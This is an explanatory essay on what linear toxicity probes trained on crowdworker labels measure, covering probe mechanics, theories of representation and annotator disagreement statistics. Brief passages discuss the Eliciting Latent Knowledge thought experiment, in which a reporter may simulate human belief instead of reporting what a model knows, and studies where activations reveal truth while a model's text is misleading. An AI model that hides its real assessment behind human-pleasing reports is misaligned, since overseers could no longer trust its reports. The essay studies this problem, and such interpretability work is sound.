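# Whose concept does a probe find when its labels come from crowdworkers?

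## What a probe is and which concepts it might be reading

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from activations, the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds internally, including information that never reaches its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a probe needs a labeling function, which gives each text a value for the concept, and a simple trainable model, which learns to predict those values from the activations.

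In a typical case, crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) mark a large set of comments as toxic or not toxic. A researcher trains a probe on a language model's activations for those comments. The probe matches the crowdworkers' labels 95% of the time on comments not used in training, and the researcher concludes that the model "has a concept of toxicity".

The figure is realistic. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports accuracies between 91.0% and 96.1% for toxicity probes on four models. The conclusion is realistic too. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues compared two versions of a small language model, one with posts from the forum 4chan added to its training data. Probes trained on human toxicity labels were more accurate on the version with 4chan data, and about 11 of the 50 words closest to the probe's direction were toxic, compared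 with 6 for the other version. The researchers concluded that the version with 4chan data had developed a "better overall understanding of toxicity".

The probe learned from the labels of crowdworkers, who certainly have a category of toxic comments. Its 95% accuracy doesn't show whether the model also has such a category, or whether the model's category is the same as theirs.

### Activations and the linear probe

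A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every vector, drawing on earlier tokens, so the vector at each position comes to carry information about the text up to that point. The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's activations. GPT2-medium, an older model that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token at each layer.

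A comment has many tokens and the probe needs one vector per comment. Lee and colleagues took a late layer and averaged over all the tokens, while Li and colleagues used the last token alone. Either way the comment becomes a single vector x, and a linear probe gives it the score

s = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the comment lies along it.

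Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It turns the score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and chooses w and b to make p high on comments labelled toxic and low on the others. It does this by minimising the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training comments, where y is 1 for a toxic label and 0 otherwise. Training changes only w and b and leaves the language model fixed. Different labels on the same comments would produce a different w.

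A probe with a thousand or more weights can also pick up chance patterns in its training comments, so researchers measure its accuracy on held-out comments. Lee and colleagues trained their probe on 90% of 561,808 comments and reached 94% accuracy on the remaining 10%.

### How several votes become one label

A comment usually has more than one rater. In Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, raters chose from "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives the dataset's definition of toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Yue (2026) reports in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that the raters saw each comment without the comment it replied to. A comment counts as toxic when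 at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic, and 66% of the comments have four raters.

Two votes out of four are therefore enough for a label of 1, so the probe receives the same label for a comment that split the raters evenly as for one that all four flagged. Requiring a strict majority would change the label of every evenly split comment without any rater changing their mind. Majority voting can also greatly reduce the share of "toxic" labels. *Venire* (2024) describes a dataset with five raters per comment in which 29% of the individual ratings were "toxic", but the majority vote was "toxic" for only 21% of the comments.

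The label therefore depends on the question, the group of workers and the rule for counting their answers. Together these define the labelers' category, or H for short, which may not match any single worker's idea of toxicity. Some toxicity labels come from a classifier instead of people. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a separate toxicity classifier to score responses written by a model, with 0.5 as the cut-off. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict the classifier's category.

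The balance of labels also affects how to interpret accuracy. In Yue's sample of Civil Comments, only 7.6% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that always answers "not toxic" is right 92.4% of the time, and 95% accuracy is only a modest improvement. Researchers often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two toxic comments score 3 and 1, and three non-toxic ones score 2, 0 and −1. The toxic comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A classifier that gives every comment the same score gets 0.5, however rare toxicity is.

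AUROC corrects for rarity, but *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that a probe can have a perfect AUROC even when its score depends partly on something other than the labeled concept. Let T be 1 for toxic comments and 0 for the rest, and let N be 1 for comments that contain a swear word and 0 for the rest. Suppose one probe's score equals T and another's equals T + 0.5N. The second probe gives toxic comments 1 or 1.5 and harmless ones 0 or 0.5, so every toxic comment still ranks above every harmless one. Both probes therefore have a perfect AUROC, but adding a swear word to a harmless comment changes only the second probe's score.

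### Four things the score may track

Suppose crowdworkers have marked the comment "Anyone who still defends this council is too stupid to vote" as toxic, and the probe gives it a high score. There are at least four explanations.

The probe may be reading surface wording that correlates with the labels. It might give a comment a high score because it contains "stupid", and so give "I was too stupid to bring an umbrella" a high score as well. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found something close to this. They decomposed the computations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into simpler features and traced which of them raised a toxicity probe's score. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responds to insults to people's mental capacity, the other to strong expletives and slurs. The model can compute little of a sentence's meaning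 by its first layer, so a probe that relies on that layer is probably detecting vocabulary. Such a probe can still be right most of the time, because insulting words are part of what makes many comments toxic.

Wording can also mislead in less obvious ways. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, on simple constructed sentences. Harmless sentences containing "homosexual" scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups more often than not (an AUROC of 0.43). Yue found that Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Neither result comes from a probe, but Borkan and colleagues trace such errors to classifiers learning the simplest associations that predict their labels, and a probe learns from labels in the same way.

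A second possibility is that the model computes several things about the comment, none of which is toxicity, and that the probe puts them together. The activations might register an insult, a sweeping claim about a group and an angry tone, all of them useful for predicting the next word, while only the probe's weights add these up to "toxic". The arithmetic makes this easy. If x is roughly a sum of feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each scaled by a strength f₁, f₂ and so on, then

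s = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + b

Training can set w to give each feature whatever weight best reproduces H, so the total on the right-hand side need not exist anywhere in the model. Lee and colleagues describe their probe's direction as "an aggregate of all the relevant signals", and in the weights of GPT2-medium they found separate vectors that promote different kinds of words: curses, words such as "delusional" and "arrogant", words of shame and disgrace, and sexual vocabulary. When they subtracted the probe's direction from the activations, the average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.453 to 0.245. This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but it does not show that the model has a single variable for toxicity, since subtracting a sum also removes some of each part. There is also no sharp boundary between what the activations already encode and what the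 probe computes. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) treats the difference as a continuum and allows that part of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself.

The third explanation is that the model does have a single variable, J, which is its estimate of people's judgment. The activations would then carry something like "most readers would call this toxic", whatever the model itself would do with the comment. Models can produce such estimates when asked. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a given comment toxic, and compared the answers with direct ratings from at least 50 people in each group. For women, the group for which they report the comparison, a single estimate from a model was about as close to the group's average as the combined ratings of three to five of its members.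 An answer to an explicit question is weaker evidence about what a model computes when it merely reads a comment. But the vast amount of human writing used to train models includes many comments together with the reactions they drew, so it would be surprising if models computed nothing of the kind while reading.

Finally, the probe may have found M, an internal variable that tracks the model's own evaluation of the comment and influences what it does. Here the model assesses the remark about the council as abusive and therefore declines to polish it for publication. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for variables of roughly this sort. It separates a model's judgment, its internal assessment, from its verdict, the answer it gives. A linear readout of whether a proposed answer was correct reached an AUROC of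 0.815 under the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" but only 0.650 when the question asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. The researchers then compared activations for the same items under different instructions, identified the few directions in which they differed, and removed these from the readout, which raised its AUROC under the negated question to 0.802. Adding the readout's direction to the activations also pushed the model towards the matching verdict in all fourteen combinations of model and dataset when the answer format was yes or no.

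Jang and colleagues obtained similar recoveries for judgments of whether a response is safe, a concept closer to toxicity. But a model that answers by estimating what most people would call safe could produce the same pattern, because it could also have an internal state that survives rewording and drives the verdict. A model may also have both M and J. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models represented both their own beliefs and those of others linearly, so a linear probe could read both.

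### The direct translator and the human simulator

The contrast between M and J has a well-known predecessor. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It contains a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The predictor would have to represent the tampering to forecast the picture, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It is trained on human answers about cases simple enough for people to judge with confidence.

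Two very different reporters fit these data. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the vault into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the same video and actions, and reports that. Christiano and colleagues describe the translator's answer as what the human "should believe" and the simulator's as what the human "would believe". The two give identical answers where people judge correctly, so training doesn't favor either there. Where people make mistakes, training favors the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces them.

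A probe that reads M resembles the direct translator, and a probe that reads J resembles the human simulator. But the reporter in the thought experiment can be a powerful network that carries out the simulation itself, whereas a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. It can therefore act as a human simulator only if the model has already computed J, or the ingredients of J, in those activations. The point about mistakes still applies, because wherever the model's evaluation differs from the crowd's, the training labels match the crowd's, and a probe that can find a good estimate of J will fit them better than one that finds M.

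There is evidence that models represent more than they express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which activations predicted whether a claim was true even when the model's text was misleading. These studies concern the truth of claims, which researchers can check.

### No answer key

Christiano and colleagues chose their example with this in mind. They note that whether a camera shows what is really happening is not "philosophically fraught". If the reporter and the human disagree about the diamond, someone can open the vault to check.

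Much probing relies on concepts of this kind. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, take a successful probe as evidence that a model has learned a concept, and say that concepts are supposed to be "relatively unambiguous between observers". One of their concepts was "snake". If a snake probe responds to a picture of a garden hose, anyone can look at the picture and see that the probe is wrong.

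Toxicity is a value-laden concept. Calling a comment toxic partly expresses an evaluation, so informed people can disagree about a comment without either of them getting a fact wrong. Amin and colleagues go further and hold that such subjective judgments have no objective ground truth. Some disagreements do result from error, as when a worker misses sarcasm or doesn't recognise a slur, and a better-informed colleague can correct the label. But suppose that everyone understands the remark about the council, three of four raters call it toxic, and the probe gives it a low score. The probe may have failed, or it may have picked up an evaluation, which the fourth rater may share, that harsh words about a council's defenders are ordinary politics. Rereading the comment won't settle which of these happened, because nothing in it shows that the three raters were right.

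This also changes what the direct translator would report. In the vault example, it reports where the diamond is, and a human who disagrees is mistaken. For toxicity, it would report the model's evaluation of the comment, which could be more lenient or harsher than the crowd's, or simply worse.

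## Deciding what the probe has to show

Scores that differ from the crowd's labels are wrong for some purposes but may be right for others. The researcher therefore has to decide what the probe's scores should measure before judging them.

### Three uses for a toxicity probe

Suppose a news site wants a probe to enforce its written policy on abusive comments. The site needs H, provided that the labelers applied the policy. The probe only has to sort comments as trained reviewers would, so it doesn't matter whether the language model uses the category. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Use and usability*, a review of what different fields mean by "representation". Engineers who adapt a trained model to a new task need it to contain the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original model used that information.

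The probe can still be wrong about which comments break the site's rules, because the crowdworkers were judging whether a comment would drive people out of a conversation. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) reports a similar case, in which two different labels on the same reply are both correct because each answers a different question.

The probe may also respond to something that the policy treats as irrelevant. Klein trained probes to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', on data where nine in ten surgeons were men and nine in ten nurses were women. Among probes with statistically equivalent AUROC on one model, changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between the two occupations' scores. A moderation probe could similarly depend on whether a text mentions a religion. In measurement theory, such a probe lacks discriminant validity, which *The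 Proxy Presumption* (2026) defines as a measure staying distinct from nuisances.

A forum's moderators might instead want to predict how members will react to a comment. H suffices if the labelers are members or judge as members do. J suffices if the model has read enough of what such people write to estimate their reactions. If the forecasts are accurate, the moderators don't need to know which of the two the probe reads, unless they want to use it for a community that supplied no labels. Only a model that estimates reactions in general could be expected to help there.

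A safety researcher wants to know instead whether a model that helps to write a harassing message registers the message as abusive. To answer this, the probe has to read M, because the cases that matter most are those in which the model's assessment differs from people's. A probe that reads J would be misleading in these cases. If nearly everyone condemned an action but the model treated it as acceptable, the probe would show condemnation and hide the problem.

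### Criteria for saying that a model represents something

A claim about J or M is a claim that the model represents something, and successful prediction alone doesn't establish that. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation: the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding includes the last criterion because representations should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentations why it fails.

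A probe is enough to test for information. Suppose that 7.6% of comments are toxic, as in Yue's sample. Someone who knows only this share faces an average uncertainty of 0.39 bits per comment (−0.076 log₂ 0.076 − 0.924 log₂ 0.924). The probe's average loss on held-out comments, in the same units, then sets a minimum for what the activations carry:

information ≥ uncertainty without the activations − the probe's average loss

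If the probe's loss is 0.20 bits, the activations carry at least 0.19 bits of information about the label. The toxicity probe passes this test easily, but the information is about H, because H supplied the labels.

Whether a model uses the information a probe finds has to be tested separately. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain why in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, using a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. In principle, a probe could do this even if the model had no representation of the board. The probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the position using rules it learned during its own training. A linear toxicity probe can't do anything so elaborate, but it does compute a weighted sum of the activations, and the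 model itself may not use that sum.

Harding's test for use is to edit the activations so that they carry less information about the property, leave information about other properties unchanged, and see whether the model's output gets worse. For toxicity, the output might be the model's decisions about which comments to polish for publication. If the edit also removed information about anger or profanity, it would be unclear whether the model had relied on toxicity or on one of those.

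The test for misrepresentation is to move the activations towards the true label and check whether the output improves. Harding's example is BERT, an older language model from Google. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Shifting the activations towards "noun" should then raise the probability it assigns to the sentence being grammatical.

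The same test is harder to interpret for the remark about the council's defenders. Suppose the activations place it among harmless comments and the model agrees to polish it. A researcher then shifts the activations towards "toxic", and the model declines. This is good evidence that the model uses the state, but the refusal is an improvement only if the crowd was right about the remark. Harding's definitions allow a label to be a probability, so a three-to-one vote could be recorded as 0.75, which preserves the disagreement but still describes the raters' judgments.

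Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four standards for belief, each a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is consistent, stays the same when a sentence is reworded, and works for logical combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
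- Use: the model relies on it, in the way appropriate to a belief, when producing its output.

They wrote these for representations of truth, so applying them to the toxicity probe takes some adaptation. Coherence is the easiest to adapt. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to the test data for a set of truth probes, and accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A coherent toxicity probe should give the remark about the council a similar score when it is reworded as "You'd have to be an idiot to defend this council, and idiots shouldn't vote". The rewording should keep the original tone, because tone is part of what makes a comment toxic and a politer version may deserve a lower score.

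Uniformity would mean that a probe trained on news comments also works on office emails and messages between players of a game. Use would mean that the state the probe detects affects decisions where toxicity matters, such as whether to polish, translate or repeat a comment. Accuracy is harder to apply to toxicity and depends partly on what counts as an error.

### Whether a representation must be able to go wrong

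People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds to these outlets exactly as it does to faces. If representing something only means carrying information about it, the area correctly represents "faces or face-like objects" and is never wrong. Its response to an outlet is an error only if we assume the area has a function, such as recognising other people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that the causes of a state can't by themselves settle what it is about. This supports Harding's third criterion, because a state that could never be wrong would not be about anything in particular.

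Herrmann and Levinstein leave out the criterion, which they consider redundant because anything that represents truth can assign a claim the wrong truth value.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects it for a different reason. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. He doesn't require success, because the same representation can support success or failure. For example, two drivers can both have a map of Toronto. One holds an accurate map the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. The other has a map that is wrong about everything except the highways, but does well by keeping to them.

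*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps the criterion but shows how much it assumes. A network might report whether two inputs are the same and be right except for one unequal pair, which it treats as equal. We could say that it represents sameness and gets this pair wrong, or that it represents "the same, or this particular pair" and gets nothing wrong. The second description fits the network's behaviour better, so calling the response an error requires a reason to prefer the first. The first may be simpler and predict better in new cases, or the larger system may treat the response as a mistake and tend to correct it.

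These positions have different consequences when a probe's scores differ from its labels. Suppose a toxicity probe gives low scores to harsh remarks about politicians' supporters that crowdworkers labelled toxic. On Harding's account, the activations misrepresent these remarks only if correcting the activations improves the model's output, so the researcher must first define what counts as better output. On Yetman's, the test is whether the model's treatment of toxic comments depends on the probed state across a range of circumstances, so the low scores don't show that the model fails to represent toxicity. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the low scores would be a serious problem only if the probe also gave them to comments whose toxicity nobody disputes.

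The argument from causal abstraction is strongest for toxicity. The model may represent "abusive, except in political argument" and apply that concept correctly. This alternative is about as simple as the original concept and many people hold it, whereas the alternative description of sameness was contrived and there were good reasons to reject it. Simplicity therefore gives much less support here to the claim that the model has made an error.

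A departure can also occur because the probe was trained on too few political comments, in which case the low scores are not evidence about the model. The model's behaviour does not always reflect its internal state either. Baker and colleagues describe people wearing glasses that shift the image they see. Their visual system still carries good information about where an object is, but they reach to one side of it. Similarly, a model might represent a comment as abusive and polish it anyway because the user asked.

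### Accuracy against whom?

Herrmann and Levinstein restrict their accuracy standard to questions with settled answers, so "Humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" can't go into the test set. The same rule excludes the remark about the council and most other comments that divide informed raters. It leaves clear cases, such as a death threat and a thank-you for a recipe.

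A probe that gets the clear cases wrong is a poor toxicity probe on anyone's definition. Getting them right does little to show whose concept the probe has found, because the crowd, the model's own evaluation, the model's estimate of the crowd's judgment and a list of violent words would probably all label those cases the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein see the same difficulty with truth, because "true" and "true and believed by most Westerners" pick out the same statements in usable datasets.

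Once contested comments are in the test set, the researcher has to choose a standard. Agreement with the crowd's votes measures how well the probe predicts H. Agreement with reviewers who apply a written policy measures how well the probe would enforce that policy. For predicted reactions, accuracy keeps its ordinary meaning, because a survey can establish how many members of a community object to a comment. The model's own evaluation has no such external standard. A researcher can compare the probe with the model's choices, but a match would show only that the probe had found M, not that M was correct.

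In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about representations of emotion in language models. Accuracy, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, has no direct counterpart for emotions. The closest equivalent is appropriateness, which is a value judgment.

A researcher can test for coherence without knowing the correct answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model can't consider both "even" and "odd" likely. In the same way, a researcher can require a probe to give similar scores to two equally harsh versions of a remark without deciding whether either is toxic. The requirement should be a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' beliefs about factual matters were rarely exactly coherent, although most needed only modest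 adjustments to become so.

The uniformity requirement also still applies, since a researcher can test whether one direction works across several settings under the same labeling rule, whether or not the rule is a good one. The use requirement applies in a weaker form. Without agreement on which output is better, an experiment can show that changing a state changes what the model does, but not that the model does worse.

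These standards don't separate M from J, since an estimate of public opinion could also meet them. Herrmann and Levinstein include "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that would satisfy coherence as well as truth does. To tell M and J apart, the researcher needs comments on which they differ.

### A model without a single concept

The model may have no definite concept for the probe to find, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated in the training data, and no edit can change the information about one without changing the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent. Baker and colleagues add that a state can have several uses, and therefore several legitimate descriptions.

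*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examines whether a model represents impossibility, but the model's errors suggest that it represents a broader category, roughly any statement that "resists an ordinary coherent reading". Similarly, a toxicity probe might have found a general expectation of trouble, which abuse, spam and bad news all raise.

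A model may also represent a concept along several directions instead of one. Herrmann and Levinstein cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separates true from false statements about cities differed between positively and negatively phrased sentences. They call this weak evidence against a single representation of truth. Toxicity covers threats, slurs and sneers, so we have at least as much reason to doubt that it has a single direction.

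A more powerful search wouldn't settle the matter. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task can count as implementing any algorithm that solves it, provided the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. An unrestricted search could therefore find a single toxicity variable in any large enough network that labels comments correctly. Linear probes limit the search, but using them assumes that the model stores the concept in a form that a weighted sum can read.

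One paper, however, gives modest support to the idea that models have a stable evaluation of toxicity. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do when screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It did for highly capable models. The support is only modest because these were beliefs about matters of fact.

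It makes sense to test whether the model has a single concept of toxicity rather than assume it. If separate directions for threats and sneers predict the model's choices better than one shared direction does, then "the model has a concept of toxicity" is too simple. The crowd's labels would still be just as predictable from the activations, and the news site could keep using its probe.

The table lists the claims a researcher might make with a toxicity probe, the evidence each one needs, and what would defeat it.

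| Claim | Evidence it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the crowd's labels (H). | The probe predicts the labels of held-out comments better than their overall frequency does. | On new comments, the probe does no better than guessing. |
| The probe can enforce a written policy. | It agrees with reviewers who apply the policy, including on borderline comments. | It often contradicts the reviewers, or its score changes when an edit alters only something the policy treats as irrelevant. |
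| The probe predicts how a community will react. | It matches new reactions from members of that community. | It matches another group's reactions but misses this community's. |
| The model estimates people's judgment (J), and the probe reads the estimate. | Where people's judgment and the model's own choices differ, the score follows people's judgment. It does so better than a text baseline, and changing the direction changes the model's answers about what people would think. | The score follows the model's own choices instead, or wording alone explains it. |
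| The model has its own evaluation (M), and the probe reads it. | Where the two differ, the score follows the model's choices. It stays stable under rewording, and changing the direction changes those choices. | The score follows people's judgment instead, or changing the direction leaves the model's choices as they were. |
| The model has a single concept of toxicity. | One direction meets the requirements for M across different kinds of abuse and different settings. | Different kinds of abuse need different directions, or a broader category predicts the model's choices better. |

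## Checking what the crowdworkers' labels contain

Any claim about a toxicity probe depends on H, the category that the crowdworkers' labels define. A researcher who doesn't examine the labels may later mistake the effect of a vague instruction or the raters' politics for a feature of the language model. Most of the checks need only the individual votes and a record of who cast them. Researchers should run the checks before training, because most are impossible if the dataset keeps only one final label for each comment.

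### Why raters disagree

Three of four raters call the remark about the council's defenders toxic, and the fourth doesn't. She may have clicked the wrong button. She may have taken the remark for a joke, since the text doesn't make its tone clear. The instructions may not have specified whether an insult to a large, unnamed group counts. Or she may have understood both the remark and the instructions, but consider harsh words a normal part of politics.

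Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed more than 120 works on disagreement among annotators (anyone who labels data). They trace the disagreement to the text, which may be ambiguous; the task, which may have unclear instructions; and the annotators, who make mistakes but also differ in lasting ways. These causes can interact. For example, an ambiguous post may divide people along group lines because each group reads it differently.

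Careless errors blur H, but more votes will average them out. Ambiguous comments don't clearly fall inside or outside H. If the instructions leave a gap, raters answer different questions and H mixes several categories. If raters differ in lasting ways, H depends on whom the researcher recruited.

### How a majority vote can erase a category

Suppose ten raters, six from group A and four from group B, label 100 comments. All ten call 20 of the comments toxic and 50 harmless. The remaining 30 mock the way people in group B speak, and only the four raters from group B call these toxic.

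Majority voting labels 20 comments as toxic, and these are exactly the comments in group A's category. Group B considers those 20 and 30 others toxic, so a probe with 100% accuracy on the final labels finds only 20 of group B's 50 toxic comments. The final labels don't show this, because the other 30 comments are labeled 0, just like comments that neither group considers toxic. With six raters from group B and four from group A, majority voting would have labeled all 30 as 1.

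Scoring the probe against individual votes reveals the loss. The probe's predictions differ from 120 of the 1,000 votes, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 88%. Its accuracy on group B's votes alone is 70%.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues developed a correction of this kind in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021). Xu and Jurgens cite it for its use of intra-annotator consistency, which is how reliably one person gives the same answer to the same item. Consistency matters because a classifier shouldn't score lower for failing to predict an answer someone clicked by mistake.

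### What agreement statistics can and can't show

Researchers usually summarise disagreement in a single number. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, define as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

When every comment has the same number of raters and two possible labels, observed disagreement is the share of rater pairs who differ on a comment, averaged over all comments. Chance disagreement is the share of pairs that differ when votes are drawn at random from the whole dataset. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

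In the example, ten raters form 45 pairs, and in a 6–4 split, 24 of those pairs disagree. The raters split this way on 30 of the 100 comments, so observed disagreement is 0.30 × 24/45 = 0.16. Of the 1,000 votes, 320 are "toxic", so two random votes differ with a probability of about 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.44, or about 0.63.

Now suppose the 30 comments still split 6–4, but the four "toxic" votes come from a different, random set of raters each time. Alpha is still 0.63, because it depends on how much raters disagree and not on which raters disagree with each other. The difference is visible in the per-annotator records. Any two raters from group B agree on all 30 comments when the split follows the group line, and alpha within each group is 1, whereas any two raters agree on only about 47% of the 30 when the "toxic" votes are random.

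Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, use two measures to test directly whether disagreement follows group lines. Both compare one group's labels with everyone else's on the same posts. Prevalence is the share of comparisons in which the labels differ. Intensity is the number of comparisons in which the group sees more hate, minus the number in which it sees less, divided by the number in which the labels differ. Group B in the example has a prevalence of 0.30 and an intensity of +1, the maximum. Random disagreement would give an intensity near 0.

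Giorgi and colleagues applied the measures to 135,556 hate speech labels from 8,472 annotators and found widespread group differences. Their annotators labelled only about 17 posts each, which is enough to compare large groups but gives little evidence of whether any one person has a consistent standard.

Alpha can be low even when raw agreement is high. Nakamura and colleagues, three PhD students in political science, each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The three agreed more than 85% of the time on those studies, but alpha was below 0.45 because people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. Toxic comments are about as rare in Yue's sample of Civil Comments, so high raw agreement would mean little there too.

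### Instructions that invite or suppress personal judgment

The question raters answer can change how much they rely on their own views. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The "descriptive" group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The "prescriptive" group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group did the same task as the prescriptive group with only a short definition.

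| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (personal feeling) | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance much as alpha does. The descriptive group's 73.9% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because that figure and the group's kappa together imply that chance alone would have produced about 67%.

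The control group is the most informative for someone choosing a dataset. Its annotators had a definition and a question about criteria, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who reported their feelings did. The posts that annotators disagreed on also didn't differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. Civil Comments also has a short definition of toxicity, so its labels probably reflect annotators' opinions more than the application of a rule.

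These figures also imply a limit on how well any single set of labels can represent the raters. If a share m of raters take the majority side on a post, about m² + (1 − m)² of the pairs agree. With 73.9% agreement between pairs in the descriptive group, even a classifier that always predicted the majority's answer would match at most roughly 85% of the individual votes. In the prescriptive group the limit is about 97%.

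Nakamura and colleagues obtained a similar effect by rewriting unclear instructions. For one concept, whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Writing the new rules themselves may have helped them agree. But several language models that had only the written rules also agreed with them more than before, reaching 0.54 to 0.64.

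High agreement under detailed guidelines shows that people can apply one definition consistently, not that they share it. A probe trained on such labels learns the guidelines' category, which suits a news site with a written policy. But if a researcher wants to study people's own judgments, the guidelines remove the relevant differences between those judgments from the labels.

### Who the raters are

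In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's beliefs predict what they find toxic. They recruited 641 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but no slurs. Participants then completed questionnaires about their attitudes.

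People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and people who considered hate speech harmful rated them as more offensive (0.45). The first correlation means that the racist beliefs scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation between people in their average rating of these posts.

Sap and colleagues' results also show that a researcher can't correct for such differences by treating some raters as generally strict and others as generally lenient. Conservative participants rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive than liberals did (−0.37), but rated the posts with swear words as more offensive (0.17). Labels from a mostly conservative pool would therefore define a category that includes more posts with swear words and fewer prejudiced posts than one defined by a mostly liberal pool.

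Beliefs predicted the ratings better than race did. Black participants rated the prejudiced posts at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants at 3.59, and the two groups' offensiveness ratings for posts in African American English didn't differ significantly. A dataset that records only demographics may therefore miss the most important differences between annotators. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, and those with more racist beliefs again tended to give prejudiced posts lower ratings.

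Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from the Perspective classifier. On prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), so it only weakly suggests that a trained classifier can agree more with some raters than with others.

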